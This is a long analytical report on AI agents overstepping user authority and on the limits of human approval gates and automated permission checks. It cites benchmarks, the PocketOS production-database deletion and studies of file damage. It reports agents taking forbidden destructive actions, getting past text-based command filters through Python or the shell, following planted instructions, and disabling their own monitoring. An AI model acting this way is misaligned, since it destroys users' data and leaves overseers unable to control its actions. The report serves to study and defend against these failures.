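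A clearer instruction would have helped, but Andrew's permission would not have been enough, because the place on the waitlist belonged to someone else. An approval gate that sent the request only to him would have sent it to the wrong person. AuthorizationBench defines the boundary by the user's instruction, which works for Emily's own mailbox. When an agent acts on a shared system, the operator's rules and other people's claims limit it too. The gym's software should have enforced those limits but didn't, so the agent could do something nobody involved had the right to allow.

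It is unsettled who should be held responsible for the harm. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, told the broadcaster that software cannot be liable because it is not a legal person. Possible defendants include the user, the developers of the agent and the model, and the company that ran the faulty booking system.

Graham Barlow, a journalist at TechRadar, now ends his prompts by telling the agent to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to do nothing irreversible without asking. This simple precaution would have covered this case and takes little effort to add, though the penetration-testing sessions show that a model may not follow it.

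### Overreach that does no damage

The stranger lost a place in a class, but Emily lost nothing she wanted. Emily's agent would pass most safety tests, because they score consequences such as leaked data, missing money or unrecoverable files.

There is a good case for doing it this way, because people have limited attention and it makes sense to spend it on the errors that do harm. Zhang, Li and colleagues count an agent adding a reaction to its user's own proposed code change as an overstep, and a rate that gives this the same weight as publishing private code is hard to act on. Strict limits also have drawbacks. An agent that checks before every trivial step uses up the time it was supposed to save, and Emily might be quite pleased to have fewer promotions. Axios points out that the persistence behind the gym incident also produces breakthroughs, such as Claude's advance on a 167-year-old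 mathematical problem after 650 failed ideas, but a failed idea in mathematics doesn't make anyone else lose their place in line.

Zhang, Li and colleagues take the opposite view, based on the law of agency. A person who acts on someone's behalf must stay within the authority they were given, and exceeding it is a breach even if no harm follows. An AI agent that exceeds its authority weakens the user's control and may leave the user answerable at work for something they never chose to do.

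Qu and colleagues use a definition in between, counting an unauthorized action only if it changes something or reads from a sensitive location, such as a folder of access keys. Deleting Emily's promotions would count, but opening an irrelevant, harmless file would not.

The strongest evidence for counting harmless oversteps comes from 91 pairs of tasks in AuthorizationBench. Both tasks in a pair involve the same forbidden action, but it directly harms safety or privacy in only one of them. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs with direct harm and 20.8% without, a difference small enough to be chance. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash held back clearly more when the action was harmful. If agents reliably became more careful as the stakes rose, Emily could treat a few deleted promotions as a minor problem. Since they mostly don't, the deletions are a warning that the same agent might also overstep when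 handling a lease.

Damage can also be hard to see at the time. An agent that reads confidential files leaves them unchanged, and the loss comes later if the contents turn up in an email. An overstep can also make other errors harder to notice. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

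An agent that oversteps without causing damage has still failed, though usually in a small way, and the overstep is worth recording separately from any harm. Tasks with no direct harm accounted for 37% of the overstepping runs in AuthorizationBench, and a test that measured only consequences would have missed them all. Emily can treat an overstep that does no damage as a warning and respond by taking away the deletion tool, which an agent that only makes suggestions doesn't need.

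## What an agent can reach and whether it can be undone

Taking away the deletion tool protects Emily's mail only if the agent has no other way to delete it. Many agents have a shell, a tool that runs any command a person could type on that computer. An agent with a shell and a saved password for the mail server can delete messages without a deletion tool. Its impact scope therefore depends on everything it can reach, and a list of its tools may show only part of that.

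### What makes up impact scope

An agent's credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens it can use) determine which systems it can enter. Its permissions in each system determine whether it can only read data or also change it. Read-only access can still do harm, because an agent that reads a password can pass it on, and the disclosure can't be undone.

The harm also depends on how many items one command touches. An agent can delete one email or empty a folder with a single tool call. Some changes affect people who never dealt with the agent, such as a stranger on a gym waitlist. The harm is also greater when the user can't undo the action. A user can restore an archived email with one click, but can't unsend one that a customer has already read.

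An agent's reach can be wide in one of these respects and narrow in another. An agent that can read every account in a company but change nothing could still leak a great deal. One with access to only a single mailbox may be able to delete every message in it.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running the model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers relied on. The database was on Railway, a cloud hosting company. There are two first-hand accounts. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gave the founder's version about 30 hours after the deletion, when nobody knew whether Railway could recover the data. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails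 fix that*, gave Railway's version after the recovery.

According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and both Cursor's instructions and the project's rules prohibited it from running destructive commands unasked.

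To delete the volume, the agent needed an API token, which works like a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent then sent Railway one request containing the token, the command "volumeDelete" and the volume's identifier. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Crane says it took nine seconds.

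When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. This fits the sequence of events, but the model generated the explanation afterward, so it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion request.

#### Where the accounts differ

Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource, so every token had full power. But Abdelwahab says that Railway offered tokens for an account, a workspace or a project, and that a project token could be limited to one environment. Crane's token had account-wide access, the broadest available. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process did not make the right choice obvious.

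The accounts contradict each other about environments, but both may be right about operations. As Abdelwahab describes them, these three kinds of token limit where a program can act but not which commands it can use there. A token limited to staging should have prevented the deletion, but one limited to production, where Crane would presumably need to manage domains, might not have.

They also disagree about the backups. Crane says Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so the deletion erased both, and the newest copy available to PocketOS was three months old. Railway's *Backups* describes daily, weekly and monthly copies, but frequent copies don't help if one command deletes them all along with the original. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site. Railway recovered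 the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

The loss was therefore temporary, but for more than 30 hours Railway could not tell Crane whether the data could be recovered. The recovery also came too late for the people who arrived that Saturday to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day reconstructing bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The businesses had not chosen to use the agent and may not have known it existed.

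### Damage faster than anyone can react

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, which is quick for a person but was far too late. If someone had deleted the same volume through Railway's dashboard, the company would have waited 48 hours before removing the data, leaving plenty of time to reverse the deletion. The API had no such delay, and as far as the customer could tell, a deletion made through it was irreversible. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to the API as well.

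The PocketOS deletion was fast because a single item contained everything. An agent can also do great damage by quickly changing many small items. In September 2026, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported a developer's claim that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The claim comes from a Reddit post that the developer later removed, so it is weaker evidence than the PocketOS case, where both companies described the deletion.

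SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that was repairing software for analyzing stock-options data. One of its tasks was to rebuild a test environment containing junctions, which are Windows pointers to folders stored elsewhere. The agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders, followed them into the live project and deleted the files it found there.

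At that rate the agent was deleting about 470 files a second. A developer who noticed and stopped it after ten seconds would have lost about 4,700 files. Deleting all the files by hand, at one every five seconds, would take a person 67 hours. At that pace, they would have many chances to notice a mistake even if nobody else was checking, and would probably recognize a live file long before the end.

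Ordinary scripts can delete files as fast as agents can, but a developer usually writes a script for a known set of files and can test it before using it. An agent may write a command and run it seconds later, in a situation the developer did not foresee.

An agent's reach can also turn a small mistake into a serious loss. In July, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explaining why GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files through Codex. Most often, the model had tried to change the setting for the user's home directory to point to a temporary folder, then deleted the home directory by mistake. This happened most commonly when users had given Codex full access and turned off its sandbox, which restricts the files a program can touch. If the sandbox had been on and allowed changes only in the project folder, the same mistake should have produced an error message instead.

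### A study of 290 file-damage reports

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) did the first systematic study of how agents damage files, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. ("YOLO mode" is slang for letting an agent run without asking permission.) They collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, 205 of them from issue pages on the code-hosting site GitHub. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software vulnerabilities. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action.

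The researchers sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits that demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. They labeled 100 reports by hand to settle the categories, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its labels.

Among the 207 incidents and exploits, 44% involved overwriting or otherwise changing files, 39% involved deletion and 17% involved leaked secrets. In 42%, the harm went beyond the project the agent was working on. One agent removed the user's entire set of programming tools while trying to fix a missing file.

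Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% were at least partly unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to reverse. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. Most users noticed at once, but 10% found out later and 8% apparently never did. Most of the cases in that 8% were leaks of secrets that security researchers reported.

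These percentages describe only the cases people chose to publish, so they don't measure how often agents damage files or how often the damage is permanent. A user who loses a thesis is more likely to post about it than one who restores a file in a minute. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the reports, more than any other product, but this may only reflect how many people use it and where they complain.

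#### Causes

The paper assigns causes to the model, the harness and the user's review of actions. One report can have several causes, so the counts overlap:

| Cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model took a wrong action | 130 | Deleted files when the user had asked it to archive them |
| Model did not follow instructions | 56 | Lost a rule when the harness compacted a long session |
| Model followed planted instructions | 21 | Leaked secrets after reading a malicious web page |
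| Harness guardrail failed | 147 | Blocked one way of deleting a file but not another |
| Harness policy was too rigid | 130 | Allowed every change inside the project folder |

Some of the wrong actions were small technical errors. One agent meant to delete a file named `~`, but the shell expands an unquoted tilde to the user's home directory, so the agent deleted that directory instead.

Many guardrails failed because they checked the text of a command and not what it would do. A filter might block "rm", the usual command for deleting files, but the agent can delete the same files with a line of Python. A rule against reading a certain file may apply only to the harness's own reading tool, so the agent can still open the file through the shell. Zhong and colleagues conclude that filters on command text are unreliable. This is well supported because the workarounds follow from how a shell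 works and do not depend on which reports the study collected.

Harness problems contributed to 218 reports and model problems to 168. Many of the 83 weaknesses are probably guardrail gaps that someone found before an agent did any damage, and such gaps count only as harness problems. The higher count therefore doesn't mean that harnesses fail more often than models.

Stricter rules can also backfire by leading users to turn protections off. A Cursor user wanted the agent to clear out duplicate files, but delete protection blocked legitimate deletions as well as mistaken ones, and the user had no easy way to allow only the duplicates. The user turned the protection off, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

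### A filesystem that can undo an agent's work

Zhong and colleagues propose to move protection into the filesystem, the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files. The filesystem handles the actual change to a file, however the agent worded the command. Their version, YoloFS, does three things:

- It holds every change in a separate area. The agent sees its own edits, but the real files stay the same until the user accepts them.
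- It takes a snapshot after each command and lists the files that changed, so the agent can spot a mistake and return to an earlier state.
- It blocks access to sensitive locations until the user decides, because nobody can reverse the reading of a secret.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code did damage in ten and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and undid it in eight. In the remaining three it accepted the changes, but the real files were intact because the user had not yet approved anything.

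In one of those three tasks, a script copied a program's source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. Claude Code noted the deletion and treated it as a normal part of the process. An agent can only undo a change it recognizes as wrong, and the inbox agent that mistakes a lease for an automated notice would see nothing odd about "one message deleted" in the list.

YoloFS did not interfere with ordinary work. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with it and 98% without it. The destructive tasks are weaker evidence about real projects, because there were only 11 and the projects had 10 to 41 lines of code. The researchers kept the projects small so that the agents could more easily detect unexpected effects. In a large project, an agent might easily overlook the few changes that matter after a command that alters thousands of files.

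YoloFS also covers only files, so it could not have held back the PocketOS deletion, which was a request to another company's server. It might have stopped the agent from getting the token, since by default it prompts the user before a program reads from their home directory. But if the token was inside the project folder, the agent could have read it without a prompt.

### How common irreversible actions are

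Incident reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often agents take irreversible actions. The best source for that rate is the sample of 998,481 tool calls that Anthropic published in February 2026. Anthropic judged 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer.

An irreversible action isn't necessarily a mistake, and most of those emails were presumably ones that someone wanted to send. The expected number of irreversible mistakes is

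N × r × e

where N is the number of tool calls, r is the share that are irreversible and e is the share of those that are wrong. With r at 0.8% and an assumed e of 1%, a million calls would produce 80 irreversible mistakes, and a hundred million would produce 8,000. A person who makes a few hundred calls a month may never see one. A company that runs agents for all its customers should expect them regularly, even though the percentage is the same.

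The 0.8% figure is a poor estimate for any particular agent. If irreversible calls were randomly distributed, a run of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of containing at least one. But they must be concentrated in certain jobs. A customer service agent may send emails all day, while an agent that reads server logs may never do anything irreversible. Nearly half the calls in the sample came from software engineering, where developers can often restore an earlier version. The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many small calls.

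Claude classified each call separately, using its surrounding context. Anthropic checked the labels against internal data where it could, but for privacy reasons it could not inspect the sampled calls. So few calls were labeled irreversible that if Claude had wrongly given that label to just 0.4% of the reversible calls, about half of those labels would be wrong. Some of the calls may also have been tests or simulations with no real effect.

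Claude could have erred in the other direction too, because a single call often doesn't show whether anyone can undo it. The PocketOS request contained a token, a command and an identifier, but nothing to indicate that Railway deleted volumes immediately through the API or that the company had another copy offsite.

On Anthropic's 1-to-10 scales, checking a system's status during heartbeats scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records for a user scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. These scores are a model's rough judgments, but they support the view that more autonomous agents are not always riskier.

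### From reading to acting

The irreversible share may have changed since February, because the tools that agents use are changing. In the UK AI Security Institute's census of 177,436 tools, Stein found that general-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or a whole computer, drove the growth in tools that can modify something outside the agent.

Agents' growing reliance on general-purpose tools matters more for the scope of their impact than the growth in action tools alone. A tool that can only send cryptocurrency is dangerous, but its reach is easy to describe. A tool that clicks a mouse can reach every account the user is logged in to, including ones the user has forgotten about. As agents rely more on such tools, it becomes harder to tell from a list of an agent's tools what could go wrong.

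Most action tools support medium-stakes work, such as editing files, although tools for financial transactions are growing quickly. Stein rates the stakes by the occupation a tool supports, using a US database that scores how consequential decisions are in each job. An editing tool therefore gets the same rating whether the agent edits a rough draft or the only copy of a contract.

Action tools can also make changes that are easy to reverse, including many edits. The download figures for 3,854 tool packages therefore can't show how much of what agents change is permanent.

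### Limiting the harm from the same mistake

Narrow credentials, test copies, snapshots and delayed deletion reduce the damage from each error but mostly don't change how many errors occur. A better model or a clearer instruction may prevent some errors. In the YoloFS tests, Claude Code still ran the destructive commands, but their effects never reached the real files.

If the PocketOS agent had made the same wrong guess with a token that worked only in staging, Railway's software would have rejected the request to delete the production volume, and the worst result might have been a confusing error message. Limiting the token this way is probably the most dependable of the four protections because it works even if neither a person nor a machine notices the mistake. But someone has to choose the narrow token in advance, and Crane didn't know how much the token the agent used could do.

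A test copy lets an agent make mistakes without harming the original, but only if nothing the agent can find there gives it access to the original. The PocketOS agent was working in a test copy, but the token let it reach the production system. Similarly, in the developer's account of the 48,000 files, the junctions led from the test environment to the live files.

Snapshots and backups are also vulnerable if the agent can delete them. Git, the standard tool for recording versions of code, keeps its history in an ordinary folder inside the project, which an agent can delete along with the rest of the project. The developer with the 48,000 missing files reportedly lost the Git history too and had no remote copy. A backup that the agent's credentials can't reach would have survived in both cases.

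Delayed deletion gives people time to cancel before the data is lost. Abdelwahab sums up Railway's approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". The delay requires little beyond extra storage, but it is wrong for data that must disappear at once, such as a password someone posted by accident. It also can't undo the leak of a secret. For email, the nearest equivalent is holding outgoing messages for a few minutes, which helps only if the user is watching.

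The delay also has to be longer than the time it takes someone to notice the deletion. PocketOS would have needed only minutes of the 48 hours. But if the inbox agent moves the lease to a trash folder that empties after 30 days, and the tenant next looks for it when a dispute arises in the spring, the lease is gone. A yearly backup of the mailbox would help that tenant more than any undo button, provided the backup ran while the lease was in the mailbox.

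## What human approval catches and what it misses

Backups and delayed deletion help after an agent has made a mistake. An approval gate lets a person stop the mistake before it takes effect, provided that person recognizes it. People can approve an agent's work in four main ways:

| What the person approves | What the person sees | Main cost | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | One command or tool call at a time | Constant interruptions | Mistakes that look routine, especially late in a long session |
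| A plan | The intended steps, before work begins | One careful reading | Wrong judgments during the work, and departures from the plan |
| Only risky actions | A few selected requests | Deciding in advance what counts as risky | Harmful actions that look safe |
| Finished work | The result and a record of the steps | Time spent working out what happened | Anything irreversible, and small errors in a plausible result |

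The inbox agent in the earlier example mistakes a signed lease for an automated notice. A user who approves each deletion might recognize the landlord's address, if the request shows it. A user who approves only a plan to "delete automated notices more than a month old" would not see the lease mentioned. A filter for risky actions might stop the agent from deleting 100 emails but let it delete one. A user who reviews the deletions after the run would have to spot the lease in a list of deleted mail while it could still be restored.

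### Approving each action

By default, Claude Code originally asked before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But they reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, which suggests that they read plans more critically.

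To find out how many people would notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it was harmless. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

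A decline like this is called approval fatigue. As people answer more requests, nearly all of them harmless, they pay less attention to each one. Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses, though, because more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from other software, or they may not have understood the command.

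The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so developers on real projects may be more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to replace manual approval as the default. Even so, real users would have to do several times better before approving each action would be a dependable safeguard.

Fatigue also leads some people to stop reviewing actions. In the study of 290 file-damage reports, Zhong and colleagues found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were auto-approved, and in 31, the user approved a request that didn't make its effect clear. Some reports involved both. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. The reports can't show how many of the 80 users would have refused the harmful action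 if the agent had asked.

### When asking more often catches less

If attention is limited, each unnecessary request uses up some of it. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a mathematical model of a tiring reviewer. It is a simulation, not a study of people. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests the reviewer has handled, and C is the reviewer's capacity, the number they can handle before they tire. Beyond C, the chance of catching a problem falls by s with each request until it reaches a minimum, r_min. Turan sets s at 0.02 and r_min at 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 therefore catches every problem in the first 25 requests, but has a 60% chance at the 45th and a 20% chance from the 65th onward.

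Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a day, ten of them dangerous, and a filter chooses which ones to show this reviewer. If the dangerous actions are spread evenly among the requests, the formula gives these results:

| Requests shown | Dangerous actions among them | Expected number caught |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 40 | 8 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.2 |

With 40 requests, two of the ten dangerous actions never reach the reviewer, but the reviewer is still fairly alert for the other eight. With 100 requests, the reviewer receives all ten but fails to catch nearly half of them.

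The benefit of asking for approval less often depends on how well the filter picks out dangerous actions. If it chose 40 actions at random, they would include about four of the dangerous ones, and the reviewer would catch about 3.6, which is worse than asking about everything.

Turan ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions, chosen to be hard to judge. With a capacity of 25, the best policy was to request approval for 64% of them, which let 42% of the dangerous actions through. Requesting approval for all of them let 57% through. This pattern follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and Turan did not fit the fatigue curve to data from real people. Anthropic's testers did get worse as they saw more prompts, but they started at 17%, whereas the model starts at 100%. The model probably gets the direction of the effect right but greatly overestimates how well a fresh reviewer performs.

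### Letting users decide what is risky

A filter also needs a definition of risk, and there is no obvious one. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions in the role of three reviewers. It labeled 87 of them safe as a pragmatic reviewer but only 45 as a cautious one.

Another option is to let users set the rules. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August with people who did not work in software, and analyzed 113 of the 121 complete submissions. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The day included 18 actions: 11 were needed for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

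One group approved every action. For another group, an AI model reviewed the actions beforehand, allowed eight and referred ten to the user. The last group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Actions outside these four kinds ran automatically.

| | Approve every action | Model selects requests | User's own rules |
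|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of requests | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average total time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The users' own rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because most of them left the decision until the assistant asked, when participants usually said yes. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions. They approved 133 such actions this way, while only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

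Broad "never" rules can also stop useful work, and in this study they blocked 11 actions that the assigned tasks required. "Never" would have been the best choice for everyone only for private information, where both actions were overreach. Participants couldn't have known this in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask".

Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Most participants in every group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many travelers would welcome, and a lounge pass is easy to accept when the money isn't real. Other approvals were more clearly mistakes. On 24 of 56 occasions, participants in the rules group approved actions they had said beforehand the assistant should never take. Participants in all three groups also reported feeling highly in control, so that feeling is a poor guide to how well a system protects them.

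The difference between writing rules and approving every action remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, but the difference between writing rules and model review did not. Yan added more than half of the rules group later and did not assign them at random, though the participants recruited earlier showed the same pattern. The study can't show why people approved more requests after writing their own rules. They may have felt that the rules had already dealt with the real dangers.

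### What a request shows

Even a well-chosen approval request can hide the problem if it describes only the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so nothing in the request reveals that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

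In their November study, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half of the proposed actions were unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces:

| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
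| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the summary showed that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It had no warning that this was a violation, so the volunteer still had to compare the summary with the instructions.

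Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The summary may have added a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, and Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance. The summary made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps; volunteers approved 7 of 30 whether they saw the log or the summary.

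Better approval requests also take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, 100 requests would take 55 minutes, about twice as long as with the short description. An interface like this is practical only if the agent seldom asks for approval.

People may also do worse when dangerous requests are rare. In Hossain and colleagues' study, half of the requests were unsafe, and people given the short description caught 45% of the unsafe ones. In Yan's study, seven of 18 requests overreached, and people asked to approve each action caught about 60% of the overreaches. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a long series of ordinary ones and caught it 14% of the time. The studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of rarity. But real agents seldom make dangerous requests, so Anthropic's setup is closest to ordinary use in this respect.

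### Plans and checks along the way

Approving a plan takes one decision instead of dozens, and the user makes it while still thinking about the task. This is a good way to catch a misunderstanding of the goal, but a plan can't show what the agent will find or how it will react. For example, a plan for the PocketOS agent's task is unlikely to have included deleting the production database.

People can also trust a plan too much. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers took a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. The high rejection rate for plans in Claude Code is encouraging, but users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they found an error.

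A check partway through a task can catch some of what a plan leaves out. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people use existing agents. When the result was wrong, they usually reviewed the steps from the beginning, found the first error, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest.

From this they built a model that schedules checks to minimize the total time for a task. It uses the agent's chance of getting each step right and the time needed to confirm a result, find an error and redo the work. Unreliable steps get more frequent checks. In an example with five steps, the agent gets the first two right 70% of the time and the others 85% to 90%. The model schedules checks after steps 2, 3 and 5.

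In a test of the schedule, 48 people supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Checks along the way cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229, or 13.5%, compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. The checks reduced the time by about 29% when the agent's error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

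These figures measure time and don't account for harm. The agent could redo any step it got wrong in the experiment, so a late check only added some waiting. If a step permanently deletes a file, the check has to come before that step, however reliable the agent usually is. In the model, people also recognize an error whenever they look for one, but in 5 of the 40 trials with the first eight participants, they failed to identify it.

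### Reviewing finished work

Reviewing an agent's work afterward doesn't interrupt anyone, and the reviewer can judge an actual result instead of a prediction. But a plausible result can hide a mistake made along the way. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find such mistakes, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and records its steps in text and screenshots.

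In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only half of the affected participants noticed.

The second study compared ways of summarizing finished work. When shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants recognized 39% of wrong answers. When shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognized 65%. The tasks differed between summaries, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. An overview of the steps can therefore reassure a reviewer without showing that the agent carried one of them out incorrectly.

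For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked that list to the detailed record and compared this new interface with the ordinary one. Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 77% compared with 73%. But when participants wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was higher with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. With only 12 participants, these numbers are imprecise, but they are a reason not to judge a review tool by how fast or satisfying it is.

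All the tasks in the second and third studies were questions with a correct answer, so a reviewer who found a mistake could discard the result. When an agent changes things, reviewing afterward helps only if someone can still reverse the change. Zhong and colleagues' filesystem holds changes until the user accepts them, so the user reviews one batch of actual changes instead of approving hundreds of commands whose effects are unclear. This is probably the best arrangement for files, although a reviewer can still overlook a bad change in a large batch.

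### What experienced users do

In data Anthropic published in February 2026, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 used it in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a move to active monitoring, in which experienced users stop approving each step, let the agent work and intervene when something looks wrong. The rise in interruptions is the main evidence, because people who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less.

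Mitchell and colleagues give reasons to suspect that scrutiny is instead eroding. They argue that overseeing AI systems for long periods weakens the abilities that oversight requires, including vigilance and critical thinking. They draw on a 1983 argument, known as the irony of automation, that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Their position paper brings together research on many kinds of automation, but it doesn't test whether Claude Code users became less careful.

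The interruption figures can't settle the disagreement. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, but someone on auto-approve has to interrupt it, so some of the additional interruptions may simply replace refusals. People also interrupt to add information or because they have changed their minds. The most experienced users may have differed from newer users from the start, since people who disliked the tool had probably stopped using it. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise in auto-approve may come from users adjusting the default to suit their preferences.

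Both interpretations may be true of the same person, who might watch a database migration closely and ignore a formatting job. Researchers can't tell which is more common from the usage data, which don't include how many harmful actions users failed to stop. Active monitoring also works only if someone is watching and the agent halts in time, so it offers no protection when an inbox agent runs at 3 a.m. while the user is asleep.

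### When the agent asks

An agent can also stop to ask for clarification when no rule requires it. AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports, citing Anthropic's research, that Claude Code does this twice as often as people interrupt it. The ratio probably depends on the task's difficulty, but it suggests that the agent starts a large share of the exchanges in which a user can correct it.

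Clarifying questions have an advantage over routine approval requests because an agent can ask them when an instruction is unclear. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study welcomed such questions and wanted more of them, preferably several at once. In AuthorizationBench, too, agents that consulted the user overstepped less often, though asking may not have been the reason.

Clarifying questions are a useful addition to approval gates but can't replace those gates for irreversible actions, because an agent that has confidently misclassified a lease won't ask about it.

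### Automatic permission checks

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic permission check that gives most of the approval work to a second AI model. Low-risk actions, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. The second model compares every other proposed action with the user's messages and a set of rules. It doesn't receive the agent's own explanations, which might persuade it to allow something it shouldn't.

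If the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. On October 22 it announced that it would do the same in most of its other apps.

The check has two stages, a fast filter and a slower review of everything the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of a set of harmful actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the review reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

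That 17% comes from only 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Ji, Li and colleagues tested this weakness directly with 128 scenarios, such as cleaning up old versions of code, varying how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the system failed to stop 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped.

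| Test of Claude Code's check | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases of overreach, March 2026 | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial data leaks, March 2026 | 5.7% |
| Stress test with deliberately ambiguous requests | 81% |
| The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers, August 2026 | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements, August 2026 | 7% |

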